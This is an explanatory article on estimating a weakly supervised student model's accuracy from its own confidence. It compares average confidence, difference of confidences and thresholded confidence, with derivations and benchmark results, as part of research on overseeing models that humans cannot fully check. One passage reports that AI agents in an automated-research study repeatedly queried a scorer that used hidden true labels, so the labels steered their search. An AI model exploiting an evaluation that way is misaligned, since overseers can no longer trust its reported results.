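# Estimating a weakly supervised model's accuracy from its own confidence

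## The setting: a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong training means fine-tuning a capable model, the student, on a task using labels from a less capable model, the weak supervisor. Researchers use it to study on a small scale a problem they expect with more advanced AI, when people will have to train and check systems whose work they cannot fully judge.

The student often becomes more accurate than its supervisor. The size of the improvement is hard to measure because measuring accuracy requires correct answers (true labels), and this setup is meant for tasks where those are missing or scarce. An easily obtained substitute is the student's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the answer it chooses. Three estimators use confidence to estimate accuracy: average confidence, difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence. All three can be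 very inaccurate for this kind of student, partly because of how it is trained.

### The 2023 design

Most work follows the design that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They took 22 public language datasets, on topics such as sentiment, commonsense reasoning and ethics, converted every question to yes-or-no, and split each dataset in half. A small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, learned the task from the true labels of the first half and then predicted the answers to the second half. A larger model, the student, was trained on these predictions, called weak labels, and never saw a true label. All the models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute.

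Weak labels come in two forms. A soft label gives a probability to each class, say 0.7 for yes and 0.3 for no. A hard label keeps only the most likely class, in this case yes. The language tasks used soft labels, while a parallel experiment on chess puzzles used hard ones, each being the move the supervisor rated most likely. The type of label affects the student's confidence. A student that fitted the soft label perfectly would answer yes with confidence 0.7, while one that did the same with the hard label would answer yes with confidence 1.

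To score the result, Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned the large model on true labels, which gave them a ceiling. They then computed the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If the supervisor is at 60%, the ceiling is at 90% and the student is at 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 available points, or 0.5 of the gap. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0. On the language tasks, students recovered more than a fifth of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. Results on chess were mixed, and students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. On reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap.

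It is a little surprising that the student can outperform its supervisor, because a student trained on unlimited data with only weak labels should learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly, errors included. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model has already learned most of what the task needs during pretraining, and that a short round of fine-tuning brings out this ability.

In the analogy, the supervisor stands for a person and the student for a system that outperforms people. Such a system might write a million lines of complicated code that no human reviewer could reliably label as safe or unsafe. Burns and colleagues name two weaknesses in the analogy. First, models trained on human writing may become very good at predicting human mistakes, whereas today's students never learned to predict the mistakes of small models, so they probably copy their supervisors' errors less than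 a superhuman model would. Second, pretraining text contains many human answers to questions like those in the benchmarks, which makes good answers easier to elicit than superhuman ones would be. Both differences make the experimental results look better than results with superhuman models might.

### Why anyone needs the student's accuracy

Anyone training such a student has to decide when to stop. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used weak labels to decide, keeping the version of the student that best matched its supervisor on held-out questions. For comparison, they also selected the version that scored best against true labels. This raised the performance gap recovered by about 10 percentage points over stopping by weak labels and by about 15 over training to the end, though they caution that the best of many noisy scores is slightly inflated. In the example above, where supervisor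 and ceiling are 30 points of accuracy apart, a 10-point rise in the gap recovered adds 3 points of accuracy.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why it matters when training stops. It analyses a simplified network with plentiful data and proves that, at a certain early point in training, the student fits every training example whose weak label is correct and none whose weak label is wrong, so further training can only teach it the errors. The paper also covers regimes that do not need early stopping, so this is one of several routes to a better student.

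The next decision is which training method and settings to keep. Wen, Qiu and colleagues repeated the 2023 design with two small open models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a gap recovered of 0.23. Nine AI agents working in parallel then reached 0.97 in five days. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against hidden true labels. The true labels therefore guided the search, even though no student trained on them directly.

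The methods that worked best on chat did not always work as well on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding, and a developer with no true labels for coding would have needed some other way to notice. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the discovered methods at production scale, the gain was half a point, which is within noise.

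The last decision is whether to rely on the student at all, which requires an estimate close to the student's true accuracy. Choosing among versions of a student only requires ranking them correctly, so we can still pick the best one using estimates that are 8 points too high for every version. But an error of that size may change the decision about whether a student is good enough to use. Burns and colleagues list estimating a student's error without any labels as an open problem.

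### Confidence, agreement and calibration

If the student gives probability 0.85 to yes and 0.15 to no, it answers yes with confidence 0.85. On a yes-or-no task, confidence never falls below 0.5.

Agreement, written G, is the share of questions on which student and supervisor choose the same answer. If they match on 84 questions out of 100, G is 0.84. If the supervisor is right on 70 of those 100, at least 14 of the matches must be shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy, so they could tell that students were copying errors.

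*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p is correct. Of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. Large networks are often poorly calibrated. In one comparison on an image task, an old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a modern 110-layer network's was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident in its predictions on them.

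Calibration is also relative to a set of labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) studies questions on which human annotators disagree, and shows that a model calibrated to the majority vote can be overconfident when measured against the spread of annotators' answers. A weakly supervised student can be measured against either the weak labels or the true ones. If 80 of 100 answers at confidence 0.8 match the weak labels and 70 are correct, then at that confidence the student is calibrated to the weak labels but overconfident by 10 percentage points against the true ones.

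The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence within each bin, drops the sign, and averages over the bins, weighting each by its share of the answers:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

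Here are two invented students, each answering 100 questions.

| | 50 answers at confidence 0.9 | 50 answers at confidence 0.6 | Average confidence | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 40 right | 35 right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Student B | 40 right | 25 right | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Both students' confidence is off by 0.10 in each bin, so their calibration errors are the same. But average confidence equals student A's accuracy and overstates student B's by 10 points.

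### When average confidence equals accuracy

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) gives the principle behind confidence-based estimates, which is that a model's expected confidence equals its accuracy if the model is well calibrated and the kind of question has not changed. The proof that follows is derived separately rather than quoted from the paper.

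If the student is calibrated to the truth, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Let w(p) be the share of target questions that the student answers with confidence p. Its average confidence is the sum of p × w(p) over all values of p. Calibration means that a share p of the answers at confidence p is correct, so those answers contribute p × w(p) to accuracy, and accuracy is the same sum. For example, if a calibrated student gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9 and 40 at 0.7, its average confidence is 0.54 + 0.28 = 0.82, and 54 + 28 = 82 of its 100 answers are correct.

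When calibration fails, the expected calibration error limits the damage. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) writes that error in terms of a quantity Z, equal to 1 minus the confidence for a correct answer and to 0 minus the confidence for a wrong one. The bound itself is again derived here from that definition:

1. The mean of Z over all questions is accuracy minus average confidence.
2. That overall mean is also the weighted sum of the bin means: Σ (share in bin) × (mean Z in bin).
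3. The expected calibration error is the same sum with each bin mean stripped of its sign: Σ (share in bin) × |mean Z in bin|.
4. The absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values. So |accuracy − average confidence| ≤ expected calibration error.

Student B is exactly at the limit because it is overconfident in both bins. Student A is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and these errors cancel. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that the measure ignores direction, so a single value can reflect a mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence.

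But computing the calibration error on the target questions requires their true labels, and an evaluator who had those could simply count the correct answers. The bound helps only if the evaluator has some reason to think that calibration measured on other questions carries over. Moreo warns that it usually does not, because calibration is a property of a model on a particular distribution of questions.

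### Which labels the evaluator has

What an evaluator can do about this depends on the labels at hand, and there are four cases.

There may be no labels at all, for example when someone receives a finished student without its supervisor. Average confidence is then the only one of the three estimators that can be used, because the other two need a labelled reference set. It must also be computed from raw confidence, and *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) cautions against reading accuracy directly from a network's raw probabilities.

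More often the evaluator has only weak labels. The supervisor can produce as many as needed, so it is easy to measure the student's agreement with them and its calibration to them. But these measurements don't determine the student's accuracy. Suppose the student and supervisor disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions. On each of those 20, exactly one of them is right. The student's accuracy could be 20 points higher than the supervisor's or 20 points lower, with the same answers, confidences and weak labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a result of this kind for linear students that predict numbers. It constructs two possible truths that fit the same inputs, weak labels and trained students. The student's mean squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's under one truth and 3 lower under the other. Under at least one of the two, any procedure without true labels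 must be wrong at least half the time about whether the student or the supervisor has the lower error.

In the third case, the evaluator has true labels, but for other questions. The 2023 experiments offer a favourable version of this case: the half of the data that trained the supervisor has true labels, comes from the same datasets, and is new to the student, so one could score the student on it. Outside the laboratory, people mostly have true labels for questions that people can answer, which tend to be easier, and accuracy on easy questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on hard ones. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than models without fine-tuning. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that even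 perfect knowledge of the labelled questions does not determine accuracy on the target questions without some assumption about how the two sets differ.

Finally, the evaluator may have a few true labels on the target questions, perhaps because experts can check a small sample at great expense. These labels could instead be used for training. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), a benchmark for weak supervision, includes a small validation set with true labels and counts weak supervision as useful only if it beats a model trained on that set alone. For their linear students, Li and Cai find that the number of true labels needed to choose among supervisors grows with the part of the problem that the weak labels leave unresolved, not with the size of the student's internal representation.

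## Computing the three estimates

Average confidence (AC) uses only the student's confidence on the target questions. Difference of confidences (DoC) and average thresholded confidence (ATC) adjust it using the student's record on a labelled reference set.

### Formulas

For AC, the evaluator averages the student's confidence over the target questions:

AC = mean target confidence

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, introduced DoC for image classifiers. It starts from accuracy on the reference set and subtracts the fall in mean confidence between the two sets:

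DoC = reference accuracy − (mean reference confidence − mean target confidence)

Rearranging the DoC estimate gives mean target confidence − (mean reference confidence − reference accuracy), which is AC minus the student's overconfidence on the reference set.

ATC comes from Garg and colleagues. It counts answers instead of averaging confidence:

1. Give every answer a score that is higher when the student is surer. The simplest score is confidence.
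2. Compute the student's accuracy on the reference set.
3. Find a threshold t such that the share of reference answers scoring at least t equals that accuracy.
4. Report the share of target answers scoring at least t.

Some papers estimate error instead of accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), which uses all three estimators as baselines, defines AC as the average of one minus confidence, so subtracting it from 1 gives the accuracy estimate. Garg and colleagues mix error and accuracy in their descriptions of AC and DoC, and at one point present mean confidence as an estimate of error, so it is safer not to implement either estimator from their text.

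### A ten-question example

Suppose the student answers ten reference questions with confidence 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, and 8 of the 10 answers match the true labels. It then answers ten target questions with confidence 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.86, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.53. Mean confidence is 0.823 on the reference set and 0.758 on the target set.

| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
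|---|---|---|
| AC | mean of the ten target confidences | 0.758 |
| DoC | 0.80 − (0.823 − 0.758) | 0.735 |
| ATC | threshold 0.65 has 8 of 10 reference answers above it and 7 of 10 target answers | 0.70 |

Any threshold between 0.60 and 0.70 has eight reference answers above it, so 0.65 is not the only one that fits. A threshold of 0.61 would give an estimate of 0.80 on the target set, and one of 0.68 would give 0.60. Ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate. Garg and colleagues prove a bound on this sampling error for the easy case in which reference and target questions come from the same source. With 1,000 reference questions, their formula puts ATC within about 9 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% probability, and with 10,000, within about 3. These are worst-case guarantees, so typical errors should be smaller.

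### Other scores, and DoC with a regression

Garg and colleagues also tried negative entropy as the score for ATC. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

entropy = −Σ (probability of class) × log(probability of class)

It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Flipping its sign gives a score that rises as the model becomes more confident.

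On a yes-or-no task, ATC gives the same estimate whether the score is confidence or negative entropy. Entropy falls steadily as confidence rises from 0.5 to 1, so both scores rank the answers in the same order, and ATC depends only on that order. With three or more classes, the two scores can rank answers differently. An answer with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has higher confidence than one with 0.55, 0.45 and 0. But its entropy is also higher, 0.95 against 0.69, so negative entropy ranks it lower.

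DoC has a second version. The formula above assumes that accuracy falls by one point for each point of confidence. Guillory and colleagues also estimated the exchange rate from data. This requires several more labelled sets, each different from the reference set in some way. For each one, the evaluator records how far confidence and accuracy fell, and then fits a line through the results:

estimated accuracy = reference accuracy − (a + b × fall in mean confidence)

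The direct version is the special case in which a is 0 and b is 1. If a were 0 but accuracy on earlier sets had fallen 1.5 points for each point that confidence fell, the estimate in the ten-question example would be 0.80 − 1.5 × 0.065, or about 0.70. The drawback is that the earlier sets have to be labelled, and they have to reflect the kind of change the evaluator is worried about.

### What each estimator assumes

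The confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. We derive the following expressions for each estimator's error from the definitions.

- AC − true accuracy = target gap. This is the definition of the gap.
- DoC − true accuracy = target gap − reference gap. DoC equals mean target confidence minus the reference gap. Subtracting target accuracy turns mean target confidence into the target gap.
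- ATC − true accuracy = (share of target answers that are wrong but score at least t) − (share that are right but score below t). ATC counts every answer that scores at least t, right or wrong, while accuracy counts every right answer, whatever its score. The right answers scoring at least t appear in both counts and cancel.

AC therefore assumes that the student is calibrated on the target set, or at least that its overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. On yes-or-no questions, AC cannot fall below 0.5, the lowest possible confidence, even if the student is wrong most of the time.

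DoC still works when the student is overconfident, as long as the student is equally overconfident on both sets. In the ten-question example, the reference gap is 0.023. If the target gap is also 0.023, the true accuracy is 0.735, which equals the DoC estimate.

ATC relies on the threshold from the reference set also working on the target set, though some answers above it may be wrong. Suppose the two wrong reference answers are the ones at 0.95 and 0.60. ATC then counts the answer at 0.95 as right and leaves out the one at 0.55, which is right. These two mistakes cancel. The choice of threshold guarantees this on the reference set, but not on the target set. If only six of the ten target answers are right, ATC's estimate of 0.70 is too high by one answer.

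A change in the mix of answers can break these assumptions even if the student treats each question the same way. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* describes models trained on unbalanced data as usually overconfident when they predict the common class and underconfident when they predict the rare one. Suppose a student is overconfident by 10 points when it answers yes and underconfident by 10 when it answers no. On a reference set where it gives each answer half the time, its gap is zero. On a target set where it answers yes 80% of the time, its gap is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, so both AC and DoC are 6 points too high. To address this, the paper fits a separate correction for each class.

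### Temperature scaling

Evaluators often adjust confidence before they use it, and the usual method is temperature scaling, from Guo and colleagues. A classifier first produces a raw number for each class, known as a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by a constant T, the temperature, before that step:

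probability of class i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The largest logit remains the largest, so the student's answers and accuracy stay the same. On a yes-or-no question, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. For an answer at confidence 0.9, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, which is a confidence of 0.75.

The standard way to choose T is to minimise the negative log-likelihood on labelled data (*Calibration in Deep Learning*, 2023). This loss is the sum of −log(probability given to the correct class) over the questions, so it is large when a model is confident and wrong. Suppose a student answers ten yes-or-no questions, all at confidence 0.95, and gets eight right. The loss is lowest when T is about 2.1, which reduces the confidence in each answer to 0.80.

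*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment* describes a different rule, which sets T so that mean confidence on the reference set equals accuracy there. This makes the reference gap zero, so DoC, which is AC minus that gap, becomes identical to AC. The paper treats temperature scaling, DoC and ATC as versions of one idea, in which a single number is chosen to make the estimate right on the reference set. On the target set, temperature scaling uses that number to rescale the logits, DoC subtracts it from AC, and ATC uses it as a cut-off.

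Temperature scaling does not change the ATC estimate on yes-or-no tasks, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Guo and colleagues also designed it for labelled and target data from the same distribution, so a temperature that fits the reference set may be wrong for target questions that differ from it.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Even with perfect knowledge of the reference set, an evaluator has to assume something about how the target set differs from it. Garg and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that accuracy on the target set is identifiable if and only if the labelled reference data, the unlabelled target questions and the evaluator's assumptions together determine the target's label distribution given the input, which is the probability that each possible answer to a target question is the true one.

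One direction of the proof is simple, because anyone who knows those probabilities can compute accuracy by adding up the chances that each answer is right. For the other direction, suppose two different sets of probabilities, P and Q, both fit everything the evaluator knows. A classifier that answers no wherever P makes yes more likely than Q does, and yes wherever P makes it less likely, has a strictly higher error under P than under Q. The evaluator sees the same data in both cases, so no procedure can return the right accuracy for both. This result concerns classifiers in general. For a particular student, the differences between P and Q could cancel, but the evaluator could not tell whether they did.

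People usually fill the hole with one of two assumptions. Covariate shift means that the kinds of question change in frequency while the chance of each answer to a given kind stays the same, and that the reference set contains every kind found in the target set. Label shift means that the true answers change in frequency while the questions that go with each answer stay the same. Garg and colleagues show that the two assumptions can give different accuracies for identical data. Here is an invented case:

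- Half the reference questions have the true answer yes. Of these, 90% are long, compared with 30% of the questions whose true answer is no.
- The student answers yes to every long question and no to every short one. It is right on 80% of the reference set.
- In the target set, the share of long questions rises from 60% to 75%.

Under covariate shift, the answer is still yes for 75% of long questions and no for 87.5% of short ones, so the student's accuracy is 78%. Under label shift, the rise in long questions means that 75% of the true answers are now yes. The student gets 90% of those right and 70% of the others, so its accuracy is 85%. The questions and the student are the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs some other reason to choose between 78% and 85%.

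### A model in which ATC succeeds, and then fails

Garg and colleagues analysed a small model with two features to show when a threshold can carry over from the reference questions to the target set. The sign of one feature always gives the true answer, and its size is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum. The other feature is a clue, +1 or −1, that agrees with the true answer on most reference questions but may agree more or less often on the target set. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and answers according to the sign of the total. Its confidence rises with the total's distance from zero.

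Invented numbers make the proof easier to follow. Suppose the reliable feature ranges in size from 1 to 5 and has weight 1, while the clue has weight 2. When the clue agrees with the true answer, the total is at least 3 away from zero and the classifier is right. When the clue disagrees, it shifts the total by 2 in the wrong direction, so the classifier is wrong if the reliable feature is smaller than 2, which happens on a quarter of those questions.

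ATC sets its threshold at a total 0.5 away from zero, because exactly a quarter of the questions with a wrong clue have totals closer to zero than that. In these questions, the reliable feature is between 1.5 and 2.5. ATC counts all of them as wrong, although the answers are right when the feature is between 2 and 2.5. These errors cancel out against the wrong answers where the feature is between 1 and 1.5, which ATC counts as right because their totals are more than 0.5 from zero.

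If the clue agrees on 90% of reference questions, accuracy on the reference set is 97.5%. If it agrees on only half the target questions, accuracy falls to 87.5%, and ATC also estimates 87.5%. The shift changed how many questions have a wrong clue but not the classifier's accuracy or confidence on those questions, so the mistakes still cancel. In Garg and colleagues' simulation, ATC tracked accuracy, while AC and DoC did not, because the classifier's confidence was badly calibrated.

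ATC fails when the reliable feature changes. Suppose the target questions are harder because the feature's size runs only from 1 to 2. The feature is then too weak to outweigh a wrong clue, so the classifier is wrong on every question that has one, and accuracy is 50%. But half of those questions still have totals at least 0.5 from zero, so ATC counts them as right and estimates accuracy at 75%.

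### How the estimators did on benchmarks

The original tests measured how well each estimator works when the target data differ from the reference data. They used classifiers trained on true labels rather than weak supervision, mostly for images.

Guillory and colleagues took 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on six other image sets with the same classes. Three were newly collected versions of ImageNet, and the others contained video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. Accuracy was on average 23 percentage points lower than on the original images. AC's estimates were off by about 9 points on average, those from the direct version of DoC by 7, and those from the regression version by 5, even though its regression line was fitted only to artificially corrupted images. Nearly all the estimates were too high.

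The estimators did much worse on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its makers chose to make ImageNet classifiers fail. AC was off by 48 points, direct DoC by 47 and regression DoC by 39. Fitting the line on the six natural sets instead of the corrupted images reduced regression DoC's error to 29 points.

A year later, Garg and colleagues compared the estimators before and after temperature scaling. The natural shifts in the table below are the new versions of ImageNet and the sketches. The unseen subtypes come from BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks that group ImageNet classes into broad categories and test a model on subtypes missing from its training data. For example, a model might learn the category "vehicle" from cars and aeroplanes, then have to classify ships. The figures are average errors in percentage points, given as a range across the four benchmarks for unseen subtypes.

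| Estimator | Natural shifts, raw | Natural shifts, after temperature scaling | Unseen subtypes, raw | Unseen subtypes, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 18.1 | 6.0 | 36–44 | 22–30 |
| DoC | 8.1 | 5.8 | 32–37 | 21–29 |
| ATC with confidence | 3.9 | 2.2 | 14–22 | 10–20 |
| ATC with negative entropy | 2.1 | 0.8 | 12–19 | 7–18 |

AC and DoC give almost the same results after temperature scaling. This is expected, because a temperature that fits the reference set leaves little gap between confidence and accuracy there for DoC to subtract. Scaling did not always help ATC. On artificially corrupted ImageNet images, it raised the error of the entropy version from 2.6 points to 4.9. On flagging toxic comments, a yes-or-no task closer to the student's, ATC's error was 7.1 points with either score, with or without scaling.

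ATC was the best of the three throughout, but its error of 7 to 18 points on unseen subtypes is too large for deciding whether a model is good enough to use. Garg and colleagues also tried the regression version of DoC on these benchmarks, fitting the line on shifted images of familiar subtypes. This roughly halved DoC's error on three of the four, to between 9 and 14 points. ATC without regression was slightly better on those three and slightly worse on the fourth, where both missed by 18 to 19 points.

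Strong results on one kind of shift do not seem to predict results on another. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, trained eight detectors, each on about a minute of radar echoes from the sea, and tested each on 70 recordings made at other hours. When the detectors had to tell targets from clutter, AC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 32 points, DoC's by 31 and ATC's by 27. With five classes instead of two, the errors grew to between 31 and 38 points. These averages give severe failures as much weight as mild ones, so they are higher than a plain average would be if most recordings were easy. But an evaluator most needs to catch the severe failures, and on those all three estimators put accuracy far too high.

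Zang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the detector giving one answer too often, a bias that its confidence does not reflect. If half the true answers are yes and a model says yes 80% of the time, at least 30% of its answers are wrong, however confident it is. An evaluator who knows roughly how common each answer is can make this check without labelling any target questions.

### Why unseen subtypes are hard for DoC

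DoC detects a loss of accuracy only through a loss of confidence. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured how closely the two move together. They trained image classifiers on broad categories, then lowered accuracy in two ways: by showing the models unseen subtypes, and by blurring or otherwise corrupting images of familiar ones. They chose a level of corruption that lowered accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and by 9.9 under unseen subtypes. Corruption makes an image look unusual, which lowers the model's confidence, but a photograph of an unfamiliar subtype looks normal.

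The effect on DoC can be calculated from their published figures. On Living-17, one of the BREEDS benchmarks, a standard network's accuracy fell from 89.2% on seen subtypes to 56.8% on unseen ones, while its mean confidence fell by only 8.9 points. Direct DoC would therefore estimate accuracy at 80.3%, which is 23.5 points too high. Garg and colleagues had found that raw DoC's average error on unseen subtypes from the same benchmark was even larger, at 30 to 32 points across two networks, though many of their target images were also corrupted.

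A regression fitted on corrupted images would improve the estimate, but not enough. On this dataset, corruption that reduced accuracy by the same amount lowered confidence by 19 points, so accuracy fell about 1.7 points for each point of confidence. Applying that rate to the 8.9-point fall gives an estimate of about 74%, which is still 17 points too high because the rate fitted on the labelled corrupted sets does not hold for unfamiliar subtypes.

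Temperature scaling has the same limitation. When Su and colleagues fitted a temperature on seen subtypes, the network's expected calibration error on unseen ones fell from 27.6 to 19.6 points. Fitting the temperature on the unseen subtypes removed most of the error, but this requires the missing labels. Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones within the unseen subtypes. Rescaling can't fix this because it leaves their ranking by confidence almost unchanged.

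Two results from Su and colleagues bear on how far this applies to a weakly supervised student, which starts from a pretrained model. On their largest dataset, starting from a pretrained network cut the difference in calibration error between unseen and seen subtypes from 19.2 points to 12.8. Calibration on unseen subtypes was also better in broad categories with many seen subtypes. All of these experiments used images, and Su and colleagues leave open whether language models behave the same way.

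## Checking which labels the student's confidence matches

If a student is calibrated to the true labels, its average confidence (AC) equals its accuracy. But fine-tuning on weak labels pushes the student's confidence towards the chance of matching its supervisor, so AC estimates their agreement, G, which can be far above or below the student's accuracy.

### Why confidence follows the weak labels

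The usual loss for training a classifier is cross-entropy, another name for the negative log-likelihood used in temperature scaling. On each question it equals −log(probability the student gives to the label). Suppose there is a group of yes-or-no questions that the student cannot tell apart, so it gives yes the same probability q on all of them. If the supervisor's label is yes on a share r of the group, the average loss is

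loss = −r × log(q) − (1 − r) × log(1 − q)

The slope of the loss is −r/q + (1 − r)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = r. If the supervisor labels 80 of 100 questions yes, the loss is 0.50 at q = 0.8, 0.59 at q = 0.6 and 0.64 at q = 0.95. The student minimizes its loss by answering yes with confidence 0.8, and 80% of its answers match the weak labels. The formula does not include the true answers. The same reasoning applies to every other group, so the student's mean confidence over all questions equals G, the share of its answers that match the weak labels.

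Soft labels leave the formula unchanged, but r becomes the average probability that the supervisor gives to yes. A student can therefore report 0.7 throughout a group in which it always matches the supervisor and G is 1. With soft labels, AC estimates the average probability that the supervisor gives to the student's answer.

A real network won't reach the exact minimum of the loss, but it can still be close to calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model is close to calibrated if no gradual adjustment of its output probabilities would lower the loss by much. They consider it plausible that well-trained networks meet this condition. The proof applies to labels from any source, so a model trained on weak labels that meets the condition is close to calibrated to those weak labels. However, the condition has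 to hold on new questions as well as training questions, and an overfitted network can fail it.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also provides some direct evidence from language models trained on the output of other language models. Students trained on the teacher's single most likely next word became calibrated to those choices, while students trained on the teacher's full probabilities did not. Longer training improved calibration measured against the quantity the student had learned to predict, but worsened it when measured against a different one.

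### The check

An evaluator can test this without any true labels:

1. Set aside questions that the student did not train on, and get the supervisor's answers to them.
2. Record the student's answer and confidence on each question, and whether the answer matches the supervisor's.
3. Sort the questions into bins by the student's confidence.
4. In each bin, compare mean confidence with the share of answers that match.

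This is the calculation behind the expected calibration error, with weak labels in place of true ones. Changing the labels doesn't affect the confidence in each bin, only the score that the evaluator compares it with. For a student trained on soft labels, the evaluator should also compare confidence with the average probability that the supervisor gives to the student's answer.

Here is an invented result for a student trained on hard labels, with 400 questions in each bin.

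| Mean confidence | Share matching the supervisor |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.62 | 0.60 |

With 400 questions, the share in each bin has a standard error of 1 to 2.5 points, so these differences could easily be noise. As far as these data show, the student is calibrated to the weak labels. AC is 0.79 and G is 0.78.

When a student passes the check, AC gives the evaluator almost no new information, because the supervisor can also label the target questions and the evaluator can count the matches directly. A student fails if, for example, it reports 0.95 confidence where only 80% of its answers match the supervisor's labels. It may have overfitted, training may have sharpened its confidence, or it may be calibrated to the truth and correct more often than it agrees with the supervisor. The check can't distinguish between these explanations.

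It is best to run the check on the target questions themselves, because calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. If the developer used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training, as Burns and colleagues did, the check needs a different set of questions, because the chosen version of the student will match those labels slightly better than it would match weak labels on new questions.

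### From agreement to accuracy

How far G is from accuracy depends on what the student does when its supervisor is wrong. The identity below is an original derivation from the definitions, not a published result. Let s be the supervisor's accuracy, m the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student matches, and b the copying rate. On yes-or-no questions:

1. When the supervisor is right and the student matches it, both are right. This adds s × m to agreement and the same amount to accuracy.
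2. When the supervisor is wrong and the student copies it, both are wrong. This adds (1 − s) × b to agreement and nothing to accuracy.
3. When the supervisor is wrong and the student does not copy it, the student must be right, because there are only two answers. This adds (1 − s) × (1 − b) to accuracy and nothing to agreement.

So G = s × m + (1 − s) × b, and accuracy = s × m + (1 − s) × (1 − b). Subtracting one from the other removes m:

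G − accuracy = (1 − s) × (2b − 1)

For a student calibrated to hard weak labels, AC equals G, so this is also the error in AC. AC is too high if the student copies more than half of its supervisor's errors, too low if it copies fewer than half, and right if it copies exactly half. The error cannot exceed the supervisor's error rate, so with a 95% accurate supervisor, AC is within 5 points of the student's true accuracy however many errors the student copies.

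The error can be large with a weaker supervisor. For example, two students of a supervisor that is right 70% of the time might both match it on 95% of its correct answers, while one copies most of the supervisor's mistakes and the other corrects most of them.

| | Copying rate | AC (equal to G) | Accuracy | Error in AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying student | 0.8 | 0.665 + 0.240 = 0.905 | 0.665 + 0.060 = 0.725 | +0.18 |
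| Correcting student | 0.3 | 0.665 + 0.090 = 0.755 | 0.665 + 0.210 = 0.875 | −0.12 |

The correcting student is 15 points more accurate but its AC is 15 points lower, so an evaluator choosing between the two students by AC would pick the less accurate one.

AC ranks students correctly when they differ mainly in how many of the supervisor's correct answers they match. For example, if two students copy the supervisor's errors at the same rate, but one matches 95% of its correct answers and the other only 85%, the first is 7 points ahead on both AC and accuracy. AC ranks students backwards when they differ mainly in how many of the supervisor's errors they copy. Without true labels, an evaluator sees only G, which combines the two rates, so they can't tell which case applies. Using weak labels as the reference set for DoC or ATC does not solve this problem.

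With more than two classes, a student can avoid the supervisor's wrong answer and still be wrong. Let c be the correction rate, the share of the supervisor's errors on which the student gives the true answer. Then (1 − s) × c replaces the term in step 3, and

G − accuracy = (1 − s) × (b − c)

On two-class questions, c = 1 − b, which gives the earlier formula. On four-option questions, a student might copy 40% of the supervisor's errors, correct 30% and choose a different wrong answer on the other 30%. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, AC is then 3 points too high, even though the student copies fewer than half of the errors.

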